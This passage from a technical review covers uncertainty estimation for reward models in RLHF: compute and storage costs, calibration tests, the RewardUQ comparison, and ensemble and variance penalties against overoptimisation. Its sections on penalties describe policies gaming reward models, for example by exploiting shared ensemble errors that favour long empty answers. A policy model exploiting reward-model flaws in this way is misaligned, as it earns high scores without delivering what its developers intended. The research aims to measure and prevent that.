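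Developers can also reduce the number of random weights inside the adapter. An ordinary adapter adds a product BA to a pretrained matrix, so the number of random weights grows with the width of the network. *C-LoRA* (2025) uses BEA instead, where E is a small square matrix and only E is random. At rank 8 and width 4,096, E has 64 entries, while a random A would have 32,768. *C-LoRA* fits a variational distribution to E, but a sampler could use the same structure. The uncertainty would then cover only new combinations of the eight channels fixed during training.

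### Using fewer bits

Storing each weight in 8 bits would halve the 7 terabytes. Zhang and colleagues tested 8-bit SGLD on small networks. On CIFAR-10 photographs, SGLD had a calibration error of 1.1 percentage points in 32-bit arithmetic and 1.2 points in 8-bit with a full-precision copy of the weights. Storing everything in 8 bits with their corrected rounding rule lowered the calibration error to 0.6 points but raised the share of misclassified images from 4.7% to 5.5%. Using 8 bits for everything hurt ordinary training more, raising its calibration error from 2.5 to 4.2 points.

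On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, the experiments produced no reasonable results without the full-precision copy. They also simulated the 8-bit arithmetic in software, so they don't measure any gain in speed.

Even 16 bits per weight can be too few at a temperature of 1. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format, representable numbers around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. The noise in the Gemma run had a standard deviation of about 0.001 per step, large enough that rounding did not matter. A temperature of 1, which gives the data their full weight, would require a step size at least 250 times smaller in the directions that the data determine, and the noise would shrink to about 0.00006. Unbiased random rounding could then nearly double the variance of each step, and rounding to the nearest value would erase many updates altogether. Keeping a full-precision copy of the current weights avoids both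 problems, and the saved draws can still use fewer bits.

### The methods side by side

The table compares the methods for a reward model with nine billion weights, a six-million-weight adapter and 4,096 features. The figures are estimates based on ordinary training taking one epoch, which is one pass through the comparisons. Unless a row lists other settings, they are for ten ensemble members or ten independent draws at a temperature of 1. The last column shows how many times the backbone must process a new response.

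| Method | Training | Storage | Scoring one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, no uncertainty | 1 epoch | 18 GB | 1 run |
| Ensemble, separate pretraining | 10 pretraining runs and 10 epochs | 180 GB | 10 runs |
| Ensemble, full fine-tuning | 10 epochs | 180 GB | 10 runs |
| Ensemble of adapters | 10 epochs | 18.1 GB | 10 runs |
| Ensemble of heads | 1 epoch | 18 GB | 1 run |
| Head with mean and variance | 1 epoch | 18 GB | 1 run |
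| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 epoch | 18 GB | 10 runs, or 1 if dropout acts only before the last layer |
| Laplace, head | 1 epoch, then 1 run per training response | 18.1 GB | 1 run and 17 million multiplications |
| Laplace, adapter | 1 epoch and a curvature fit | Slightly over 18 GB | 1 run forwards and 1 backwards |
| Variational Gaussian or SWAG, adapter | 1 epoch or more | Slightly over 18 GB | 10 runs |
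| Sampled head, 1,000 draws | 1 epoch, then 1 run per training response | 18 GB | 1 run and 4 million multiplications |
| SGLD, adapter | About 100 epochs | 18.1 GB | 10 runs |
| SGLD, all weights | About 100 epochs | 180 GB | 10 runs |
| SGLD, all weights, Gemma settings, 400 draws | 3.6 epochs | 7 TB | 400 runs |
| HMC, all weights, at the rate of the CIFAR-10 experiment | About 700,000 epochs | 180 GB | 10 runs |

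## Testing whether the uncertainty is right

An accurate SGLD draw takes about ten times the compute of an ensemble member, so a developer needs evidence that the extra compute produces better error bars. No single test is enough, because useless estimates can pass any one of the common tests.

### Calibration of the preference probabilities

The usual first test compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The developer sorts the comparisons into bins by predicted probability and computes the expected calibration error,

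ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |f_m − p_m|.

Bin m contains n_m of the n comparisons, p_m is their average predicted probability, and f_m is the share in which the annotator chose the first response. If a bin's average prediction is 0.8 and annotators chose the first response 70% of the time, its gap is 0.1.

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. If the developer evaluates the pairs only in that order, the first response always wins, so every observed frequency is 1 and even a perfectly calibrated model looks underconfident. *RewardUQ* therefore counts every pair twice, once in each order, reversing the label the second time. If the model gave the chosen response a probability of 0.3, the reversed pair counts as a prediction of 0.7 that turned out wrong.

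Even as a test of probabilities, ECE has weaknesses. A model that always answers 0.5 has an ECE of 0, because exactly half of the labels favour the first response when each comparison is counted in both orders. Small bins, by contrast, inflate ECE. If all the true probabilities are 0.5 and each bin holds six comparisons, a perfectly calibrated model still has an average gap of 0.16. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) relies mainly on log loss and the Brier score instead. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 scores 0.25.

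The worse of two models can also have the lower ECE. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested AI judges, language models that compare two responses and state a probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash supplied ten labels per pair, each under a randomly chosen persona. One version of the Gemma 2 9B judge had its outputs rescaled by a single constant, and another was trained by reinforcement learning on the Brier score. The rescaled judge had the lower ECE (0.083 against 0.088). But the trained judge's probabilities were closer to the actual split of labels (mean squared error 0.076 against 0.084), and it matched the majority label more often (87.1% against 80.7%).

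A more serious limitation is that ECE cannot test epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a model gives 0.5 to comparisons like the autumn poems and the Welsh compressor. Annotators split evenly on each pair of poems. For the compressor questions, the true probability that an annotator prefers the first response is 0.95 for half the pairs and 0.05 for the rest, so half the labels again favour the first response. The calibration error is 0 for both groups. The epistemic variance should be 0 for the poems and 0.20 for the compressors, but swapping the two values would leave ECE unchanged.

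Averaging over the posterior doesn't reveal the difference either, as the Laplace example showed with its values of 0.73 and 0.70. Gleave and Irving's ensembles were well calibrated, but their disagreement correlated only weakly with their error.

### Upper and lower bounds

*RewardUQ* extends the calibration test to the bounds on each preference probability. Its expected bound calibration error is

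EBCE = Σ (n_m / n) × max(f_m − h_m, 0),

where the bins now group comparisons by upper bound and h_m is the average upper bound in the bin. The lower bounds need no separate test. The lower bound on A beating B is one minus the upper bound on B beating A, so with both orders included the two errors are equal.

This test counts observed frequencies above the upper bound but doesn't penalise bounds for being too high, so an upper bound of 1 on every comparison gets a perfect score despite being useless. Bounds with no width can also do well. Their upper bound is the predicted probability, and EBCE is then exactly half of ECE, because every excess with a comparison in one order is a shortfall with the order reversed. A model with an ECE of 0.02 and no error bars would have an EBCE of 0.01.

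Averaging within bins can also hide violations. Suppose every comparison in a bin has an upper bound of 0.8, but the true probability is 0.95 for half of them and 0.55 for the other half. The observed frequency is about 0.75, so the bin passes even though the true probability exceeds the bound for half of its comparisons.

A developer who knows the true probabilities can test whether intervals are too narrow or too wide. 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time, and among methods that achieve this, the one with the narrowest intervals is best. Quantile loss combines the two requirements. For a predicted 90th percentile q and a true value y, it is 0.9 × (y − q) if y is above q and 0.1 × (q − y) if y is below, so a bound that is much too high also raises the loss.

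*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses a quantile loss for process reward models, which estimate the chance that a partly written solution will reach the right answer. These models are easier to test than ordinary reward models because the developer can have a language model finish the same solution many times and count the successes. Testing an ordinary reward model this way would take repeated human judgements of the same pair of responses, which are expensive.

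### The RewardUQ comparison

*RewardUQ*, published in February 2026, is the broadest comparison of these methods on reward models. It covers four of them:

- an ensemble of 20 small heads on a frozen backbone, each with two layers
- an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters of rank 16
- dropout on a model trained with direct preference optimisation, with 20 random masks
- a Laplace approximation on a linear head.

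The backbones were Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen3 models trained further on about 26 million preference pairs. The adapter ensemble and dropout ran only on models with up to 4 billion parameters. Each method was trained separately on three preference datasets: UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). The final test was RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

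To rank the methods, *RewardUQ* calls a prediction confident if the score intervals of the two responses don't overlap. Let T and F be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of confident ones among them. The ranking score is

CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT),

where α sets the trade-off between confidence and accuracy. *RewardUQ* uses α = 0.2. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 pairs right, 350 of them confidently, and 300 wrong, 50 of them confidently. Its score is

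350/760 − 50/440 = 0.35.

Each additional confident answer raises the score by 1/760 if it is right and lowers it by 1/440 if it is wrong, so confidence raises the expected score whenever the answer has more than a 63% chance of being right. If the model were confident about all 1,000 pairs, it would still score 0.24, although its error bars would carry no information.

A model can therefore score high on accuracy alone. A model that is right 90% of the time and always confident scores 0.62, while the model with informative error bars scores 0.35. With α = 0, any model that is always confident scores 0, but the score then ignores accuracy, so *RewardUQ* chose a value in between.

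No method had the best ranking score in every setting. The Laplace head led in most of them, but the ensemble of heads beat it when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered most. Both the Laplace head and the ensemble depended on a backbone with reward-model training, and without one they fell behind dropout. Part of the benefit of such a backbone is accuracy, since the Skywork models also chose the right response more often.

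*RewardUQ* found diminishing returns from larger models and attributes them to overconfidence. As model size increased, confident right answers increased faster than confident wrong answers decreased. The calibration plots are more mixed, because the smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 0.5 but were slightly overconfident in their more extreme predictions.

The methods differed little in calibration. For the two models that *RewardUQ* examined closely, Qwen3 with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, ECE was below 0.1 and the bound error was below 0.01. Across all settings, the bound error typically stayed below 0.04, but it rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model. A bound error of 0.04 is weak evidence of good error bars, because a model with an ECE of 0.08 would get the same bound error without any error bars.

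The width of the bounds was also partly a free choice. *RewardUQ* set the bounds at two standard deviations for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but at half a standard deviation for the Laplace head. A different multiplier would change which predictions count as confident, and so could change the ranking.

*RewardUQ* included no posterior sampler, so it provides no evidence about SGLD. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, did include one, but on tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units. These reward models learned from 60 synthetic comparisons between movements of a simulated walking robot. The sampler explored only the last layer's weights. Zhou and Biyik compared it with an ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and their own method, which updates a Gaussian over 200 directions in weight space after each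 comparison. Their method had the lowest ECE and the ensemble had the lowest Brier score, so the sampler was best on neither. The calibration test covered one task and three seeds, and neither measure shows whether the spread of the draws matched their errors.

### Comparing uncertainty with error

A more direct test is to rank the comparisons by estimated uncertainty and by actual error, then measure how well the two rankings agree. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The error here is the distance between the predicted and true preference probabilities, so the developer has to know the true probability or estimate it from many labels.

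*Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) ran this test on an AI judge built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra. The judge read descriptions of 500 three-sided dice and predicted how often each side would come up. Some descriptions gave the bias almost exactly and others gave no information. A small statistical model then estimated how many observed rolls each prediction was worth, and combined the prediction with up to ten actual rolls. Lail had set the biases, so the true randomness of each die and the true error of each estimate were known.

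| Estimate | Correlation with true randomness | Correlation with true error |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | 0.45 | −0.12 |
| Epistemic | 0.08 | 0.66 |

Each estimate tracked the quantity it was meant to measure and hardly varied with the other. But the test was easy, because the statistical model was given which of four levels of detail each description had. A reward model gets no such label for how familiar a response is.

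The judge's stated confidence was not a useful guide to its accuracy. It averaged 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the bias and 15 when the description nearly revealed it. Across all the dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors.

Lail also used ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 annotators judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The judge's predicted splits among annotators were about three times as far from the real ones as sampling noise would explain, while its stated confidence averaged above 90. The estimated value of its predictions was nearly the same for every item, so the epistemic ranking mostly followed how few labels each item already had, and counting labels worked about as well. Any uncertainty estimate should beat a baseline this simple.

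Most preference datasets have only one label per pair, which is not enough for this test. In the poem and compressor example, single labels split evenly in both groups. Now suppose two independent annotators judge each pair. On the poems they agree 50% of the time, and on the compressor questions they agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. In general, for a group of pairs with a calibrated prediction of p,

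agreement rate = p² + (1 − p)² + 2 × average squared error,

where the error is the gap between p and each pair's true probability. A developer can sort pairs by estimated uncertainty, collect two labels for each, and check whether this excess agreement is larger where the estimate is higher. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) uses the same principle in training, where a network learns to predict two outcomes for the same input.

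Two labels per pair give little information about any single pair, but they are enough to estimate the agreement rate across a large group. With 1,000 pairs, that rate has a standard error of at most 0.016, so 50% agreement is easy to distinguish from 90%.

Rank correlation doesn't test the size of the error bars, because doubling every uncertainty leaves the ranking unchanged. A developer who plans to subtract the uncertainty from the score therefore also needs the two-sided interval test.

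### Calibration under distribution shift

Uncertainty estimates that are accurate on familiar data may not be accurate on new data. Afrin and Shihab tested this by having thirteen AI judges state the probability that an answer was correct, across eight tasks including arithmetic, summarisation and programming. They fitted a correction to the stated probabilities on one task and applied it to another.

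The eight main judges had an average uncorrected Brier score of 0.414, far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.5. The table covers 448 transfers from one task to another. Platt scaling adjusts both the slope and the offset of the probabilities on a logistic scale, while temperature scaling adjusts only the slope.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
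|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling, fitted on the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Reusing a correction from an old task was riskier for better judges, which also had less room to improve. For four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on the old task made calibration worse in 55% of transfers. These corrections don't change the order of the answers as long as the fitted slope is positive, so a judge's probabilities can become misleading while it still ranks answers just as well.

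Afrin and Shihab also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled examples alone. If the judge could be right either 25% or 75% of the time on the new task, and the examples look the same in both cases, any stated probability is off by at least 0.25 in one of them. The same holds for a reward model scoring an optimised policy's responses, so the developer needs some labels on those responses.

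The experiment was small, with 24 test items per transfer, and it measured whether single answers were correct rather than which of two answers was preferred. But work on process reward models has found similar failures. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) reports that these models consistently overestimate the chance of success, especially when a weaker language model writes the solution or the problems come from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. Standard corrections did poorly on AIME, but *Distributional Process Reward Models* found that its own correction usually helped there, most of all for the weakest language models. Its results on easier problems are less informative because they include data that the correction was fitted to.

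*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of these errors. The model may have learned too little from its data, or its training labels may have come from a different language model, usually a stronger one. Suppose the stronger model would complete a partial solution correctly 80% of the time and the weaker one 50%. A process reward model that has learned its labels perfectly returns 0.8, which is 0.3 too high for the weaker model. Every member of an ensemble would also return 0.8, so their disagreement would be zero.

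Qiao and colleagues observed both causes in a process reward model for problems with images. When the same language model produced the training labels and completed the test solutions, errors centred on zero for familiar problems and were much larger for a type of geometry problem left out of training. When a weaker language model completed the test solutions, the predictions were too high even on familiar problems. An ordinary reward model doesn't predict what a particular language model will do next, so the second cause doesn't apply in the same form. A close equivalent would be training a reward model on one group's preferences and then using it for another group.

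### Predicting several labels at once

A test of joint predictions checks whether the model represents what its errors have in common. Suppose the rival length and correctness models from earlier are equally plausible. They give a short correct answer probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 against a long wrong one, or 0.5 on average. For two such comparisons, the probability that annotators choose the short answer both times is

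½ × 0.95² + ½ × 0.05² = 0.45.

A model that treats each comparison as a coin flip gives a probability of 0.25 that annotators choose the short answer both times. Both models have a log loss of 0.69 on each comparison on its own. The joint log loss is −log of the probability given to the whole set of labels. If annotators choose the short answer both times, it is 0.79 for the pair of rivals and 1.39 for the coin flip. If they split, it is 3.05 for the pair of rivals and still 1.39 for the coin flip, so the test also penalises a model for expressing epistemic uncertainty when the randomness is in the labels.

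*Epistemic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that a low enough joint loss guarantees good decisions, but that a low loss on single predictions does not. Two comparisons drawn at random usually have little in common, so their joint loss adds almost no information to their separate losses. The paper's solution, dyadic sampling, draws two inputs and repeats them with fresh labels to make a longer set. This again requires an annotator or simulator that can label the same input many times.

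Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (*Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, 2024) applied the test to reward models built on Google's Gemini Nano. They simulated the human choices with a reward model built on the larger Gemini Pro. They compared an ordinary reward model with one that takes an extra random input, so that each random value produces a different plausible set of scores. The two had similar losses on single comparisons, but the second had a much lower joint loss. This is some of the clearest evidence that ordinary accuracy measures can miss a difference in epistemic uncertainty. But both models used a frozen backbone, and the responses came from Gemini Nano before any optimisation.

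### What a convincing test needs

No published test described here combines a reliable measure of the truth, responses from an optimised policy and enough separately trained reward models.

A developer can use either repeated human labels or a simulated labeller with known probabilities as the ground truth. Ten labels per pair leave a standard error of up to 0.16 in the estimated probability, and 100 labels reduce it to at most 0.05. The labels have to come from different annotators, because asking one repeatedly measures its randomness but misses its systematic errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time when asked again, but with one another only 76% of the time. Simulated labels are cheap, but a simulated labeller that shares a pretrained model with the reward model may also share its errors. A sensible plan would use a simulated labeller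 for the main test and have people check a few hundred pairs.

The responses should come from a policy at several stages of optimisation against the reward model under test. RewardBench can't replace them, because its responses weren't chosen to score highly on that model. At each stage, the developer can check whether the estimated uncertainty predicts the reward model's error better than response length or the KL divergence from the starting policy does. If it doesn't, the simpler measure would work at least as well.

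Several training seeds are necessary because all of one reward model's errors come from the same training run, however many pairs the developer tests. A large count can be misleading, as in Afrin and Shihab's study of transferring a judge's corrections from one task to another. They measured the correlation between the harm from a transfer and the difference in the judge's accuracy on the two tasks, which was 0.25 over 448 transfers. If the transfers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.16 to 0.34. But they came from only eight judges and eight tasks, and allowing for this widened the interval to between −0.09 and 0.55, which includes zero.

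Lail knows of no public dataset that has many labels per item and also varies how familiar the items are to the judge. A developer would probably have to build one for reward models, starting with the optimised policy's responses and collecting at least two independent labels for each pair.

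## Penalising uncertain rewards during optimisation

A developer who has an uncertainty estimate can use it to make the optimiser more careful. The usual way is to replace each score with a lower confidence bound,

penalised score = r − k × u,

where r is the score, u is its uncertainty, and k is a multiplier that the developer chooses.

### Three rules applied to two responses

Suppose best-of-N has two leading candidates. Response A scores 3.0 with an uncertainty of 1.5, and response B scores 2.4 with an uncertainty of 0.3. Ordinary best-of-N returns A. Subtracting k times the uncertainty gives penalised scores of 3.0 − 1.5k for A and 2.4 − 0.3k for B, which are both 2.25 at k = 0.5. B wins for any larger k. At k = 1, for example, B scores 2.1 and A scores 1.5.

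Another rule takes the lowest score in the ensemble. It has no multiplier, but its penalty tends to grow with the number of members. If the members' scores follow a normal distribution, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. With five members, A would typically get about 1.3 and B about 2.1.

A developer can also discard every response whose uncertainty exceeds a limit. A limit of 1.0 removes response A. In reinforcement learning, discarding is weaker than a penalty because it does not train the policy to avoid similar responses. Hahami and colleagues mention a related approach that sends uncertain cases to a stronger AI judge.

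Some researchers subtract a multiple λ of the variance u² instead of the standard deviation. The choice between A and B then flips at λ = 0.28. Doubling every score would halve that value but leave k = 0.5 unchanged, so λ does not carry over between reward models with different scales.

A variance penalty is less affected by the arbitrary constants that ensemble members add to their scores. Suppose each member adds the same constant to both responses, and these constants have a variance of 4 across members and are independent of the members' other disagreements. The variances rise to 6.25 and 4.09, but their difference stays the same, so the choice still flips at λ = 0.28. The standard deviations rise to 2.50 and 2.02, and k now has to reach about 1.25 to flip the choice.

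These constants can be large in practice. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, compared ten heads on a shared Gemma backbone. On the reasoning questions in RewardBench, the median variance across heads was 4.44 for a response's score but only 0.01 for the margin between the two responses. On ordinary chat, these medians were 3.81 and 1.38.

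### Setting the multiplier

If the true score is normally distributed around r with standard deviation u, it exceeds the lower bound r − ku 84% of the time at k = 1 and 95% of the time at k = 1.64. Error bars are rarely that reliable, so a developer usually has to try several values of k and have people or a stronger reward model judge the chosen responses.

Hahami and colleagues derive a multiplier from theory. They imagine an adversary who can make the rewards worse than the reward model's distribution suggests, but pays a cost of β for each unit of KL divergence from that distribution. The worst-case reward is

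−β × log(average of exp(−r/β)),

which for a normal distribution equals the mean minus u²/(2β). If β is also the coefficient of the KL penalty on the policy, the developer has nothing left to tune. A very large β gives the ensemble mean, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. In the example, the choice flips at β = 1.8.

The Gaussian formula gives a much larger penalty than experiments have used. At β = 0.01, a common setting in the experiments below, it gives λ = 50 and would subtract 112 points from A. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used values of λ such as 0.1 and 0.5. The exact expression can't fall below the lowest member's score, and with five members at β = 0.01 it exceeds that score by at most 0.02, so it is nearly the same as the lowest-score rule. Hahami and colleagues note that β need not have the same value in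 its two uses. They also calculate that a variance estimated from five members has a relative error of about 71%, which a large λ would amplify.

Too much caution makes the optimiser reject good responses because they are unusual. If r were the correct average over the posterior, choosing B would sacrifice 0.6 points of expected quality in exchange for less risk. A penalty can raise expected quality only if high, uncertain scores tend to be too high. Suppose true quality varies between responses with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and the score adds an independent error of size u. The best estimate of quality is then

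r × τ² / (τ² + u²).

With τ = 1, this gives 0.92 for A and 2.20 for B. With τ = 3, it gives 2.40 for A and 2.38 for B, so A scores slightly higher. The right amount of caution therefore depends on how much responses really differ and on the size of the error bars.

### The first systematic test

Coste and colleagues adapted Gao and colleagues' experiment. Their gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences. A 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model wrote pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better response in each pair. In one version of the data, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They trained ensembles of five reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters each. The models in an ensemble differed only in their random seeds.

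The study compared three rules for combining an ensemble's scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus λ times the variance. In best-of-N with the 44-million-parameter models and N up to 12,500, all three rules beat the average single reward model, with final gold scores about 30% higher with clean labels and about 75% higher with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the lowest score and the variance penalty did not.

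In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it with almost no reduction in gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong to prevent it, which lowered the final gold score considerably.

Win rates help separate the effect of averaging from that of the penalty. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the gold model rated the ensemble's response above a single reward model's. All results use noisy labels, and the penalty uses λ = 0.5.

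| Optimisation and size of each member | Mean | Mean minus variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Best-of-N, 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-N, 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

In best-of-N, most of the gain came from averaging, which agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' findings. In reinforcement learning, the penalty added seven or eight points, though win rates varied by about 3.5 points depending on which single model was the opponent.

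The penalty also kept the policy away from unfamiliar responses, on which the ensemble members disagreed more. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when the policy optimised the mean, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty. Reversed labels don't favour any particular kind of response, however, so the experiment provides little evidence about systematic biases among annotators.

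Ensemble members need not be full models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) trained 1.3-billion-parameter policies against an ensemble of three separate reward models or one of three linear heads on a shared backbone. The two sets of policies scored similarly under a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, and both ensembles reduced overoptimisation.

### Caution without a posterior

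Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, obtain a penalty from a single reward model without sampling or approximating its weight posterior. They train a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce the features at the reward model's tenth layer. The predictor trains on the language model's own responses to prompts from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and needs no preference labels. They use its squared error on a new response as u, assuming that the predictor does worse on unfamiliar text. The name "caution" refers to curiosity methods in reinforcement learning, which reward an agent for reaching states where a similar predictor fails.

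They tested the method on best-of-N with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a small open reward model, and counted a response as good if its final answer was correct. They used the same predictor on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics, and BIG-Bench Hard, which has other kinds of reasoning problems. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
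|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

The penalty clearly limited the damage from a large N. Yu and colleagues report a gain of 15.5% on GSM8K, but that figure compares the combined method's best accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512. When both use N = 512, the relative gain is about 13%, or 9.6 percentage points.

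Surprisingly, on the two unfamiliar benchmarks, choosing the most typical response regardless of its reward worked better than using the reward model at all. The examples that Yu and colleagues discuss suggest that this was because the reward model gave high scores to long answers that ignored the required format, while the predictor had been trained mostly on properly formatted ones. In one case, the penalty moved a correct, well-formatted answer from 976th out of 1,000 to first. A simple format check might achieve some of the same gain.

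The predictor's error therefore measures how unusual a response looks rather than epistemic uncertainty about its reward. Collecting more preference labels would not necessarily reduce this error. More accurate predictors were also less useful. Predictors with a reconstruction error of 0.13 reached 78–80% on GSM8K at N = 512, while those with errors of 0.24 to 0.28 reached 81–82%. Yu and colleagues attribute this to strong predictors also learning to reproduce unfamiliar features.

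They put the reward and penalty on a common scale, then tuned the balance between them. Accuracy at N = 512 rose from 71.2% with no penalty to 81.0% at a penalty weight of 0.8, then fell to 79.8% at 1.0, where only the penalty was used. If 0.8 is a share of the total weight, the penalty counted four times as much as the reward. A penalty this heavy would be a poor choice with a more reliable reward model.

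Yu and colleagues didn't test an ensemble, so their study doesn't show whether caution works better than one. They reject ensembles, arguing that training several reward models takes too much compute and that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. The compute objection hardly applies to an ensemble of several heads on one backbone, which would have been a natural comparison.

### Penalties on 7-billion-parameter policies

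*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* penalises uncertainty using five adapters trained with the diversity term described earlier. The policy's reward is the adapters' mean score minus a multiple of (u − ū), where u is the response's uncertainty and ū is the average uncertainty of the responses seen so far. Subtracting ū keeps the penalty from lowering every reward as training proceeds.

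On Reddit summaries, a 1.3-billion-parameter policy overoptimised the ensemble's mean score but not the penalised one, across four seeds. The penalised policy got a lower score from the reward model but a higher score from the 6-billion-parameter gold model. The method also beat ordinary training on an assistant task where the policy and reward model were both 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. That result is weaker evidence because the judge had only 3 billion parameters, though it was trained on more comparisons.

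Banerjee and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on a policy of this size, in a paper first posted in 2024 and since revised. They want to minimise risk, which they define as the chance that the optimised policy is worse than the starting one. Their method divides rewards by their variance instead of subtracting a penalty:

S = (r − c) / u², where c = Σ(r/u²) / Σ(1/u²).

The sums run over responses to the same prompt. Suppose a third response, C, scores 1.0 with an uncertainty of 0.3. Then c is 1.73, and S is 0.57 for A, 7.49 for B and −8.06 for C. The policy shifts probability mainly from C to B, and A's probability changes little. Subtraction would push a response with a low but uncertain score down even further, whereas division mostly leaves its probability unchanged.

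This direction provably minimises risk for small updates if the reward errors are Gaussian with known variances and are independent between responses. The reinforcement learning version keeps the usual KL limit on the policy, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

The main test used a 1-billion-parameter Llama reward model with 20 heads and the same kind of gold model that Coste and colleagues used. The table shows how often the final policy did worse than the starting one, for three limits on how far it could move. The subtraction rule used λ = 0.1.

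| Policy | Rule | Limit 0.5 | Limit 2 | Limit 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Ordinary reward | 15.5% | 20.2% | 37.8% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Subtract variance | 15.7% | 20.3% | 37.2% |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | Divide by variance | 14.8% | 18.7% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Ordinary reward | 27.7% | 47.2% | 64.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Subtract variance | 26.7% | 46.2% | 62.3% |
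| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Divide by variance | 7.0% | 5.8% | 4.7% |

Division made a large difference for the Qwen policy, and subtraction made almost none. But Banerjee and colleagues took λ = 0.1 from Coste and colleagues, whose reward models may have had a different scale. The heads also predicted only 58.6% of held-out human choices on average, so there was a lot of noise to suppress. And the measure is how often the policy got worse, which could favour a method that changes the policy very little.

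The theory helps explain why subtraction did well in one study and poorly in the other. Banerjee and colleagues assume that errors are as likely to be negative as positive, so the reward model doesn't overrate uncertain responses on average. In their simulations with 50 to 1,000 options, ordinary updates made the policy worse 16–19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for division and 20–33% for subtracting the full variance. Subtraction makes more sense after heavy optimisation, when the reward model overrates most of the highest-scoring responses.

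### Errors that every member shares

A penalty prevents overoptimisation only if uncertainty rises where the policy exploits the reward model. Suppose an ensemble has five members, each member's error has a variance of 1, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.8. The expected variance between their scores is only 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.45. This is about half the standard deviation of the error of their mean, which is √(0.8 + 0.2/5), or 0.92. Doubling the penalty's multiplier would correct for the difference if the correlation were the same for every response.

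Increasing the penalty on ensemble disagreement probably isn't enough to prevent over-optimisation, because all the members may share some misconceptions. For example, they might all rate a long, empty answer at about 4.0, with a spread of 0.1, when its true quality is 1.0. A good answer might score 3.5, its true quality, with a spread of 0.5. If the penalty is k times the spread, the penalised scores are 4.0 − 0.1k and 3.5 − 0.5k, so the empty answer scores higher at every k, and the gap grows as k increases. Training on the penalised score therefore gives the policy an incentive to find such answers. The list-heavy responses that the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues overrated are a real case.

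There is limited evidence that uncertainty rises where the reward model is wrong. Coste and colleagues showed that disagreement grows during optimisation, but so does the KL divergence, which any developer can measure with one reward model. The LoRA study found that the uncertainty of a plain adapter ensemble rose quickly up to a KL divergence of about 50, then barely distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimised policy. With the diversity term, uncertainty rose more gradually.

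Yu and colleagues prove that their penalty improves best-of-N in a simplified linear model. They assume that the reward model errs only on features that don't vary in the predictor's training data. A bias learned from the comparisons, such as a preference for length, violates this assumption, because length varies in the predictor's training data too.

### Simpler controls

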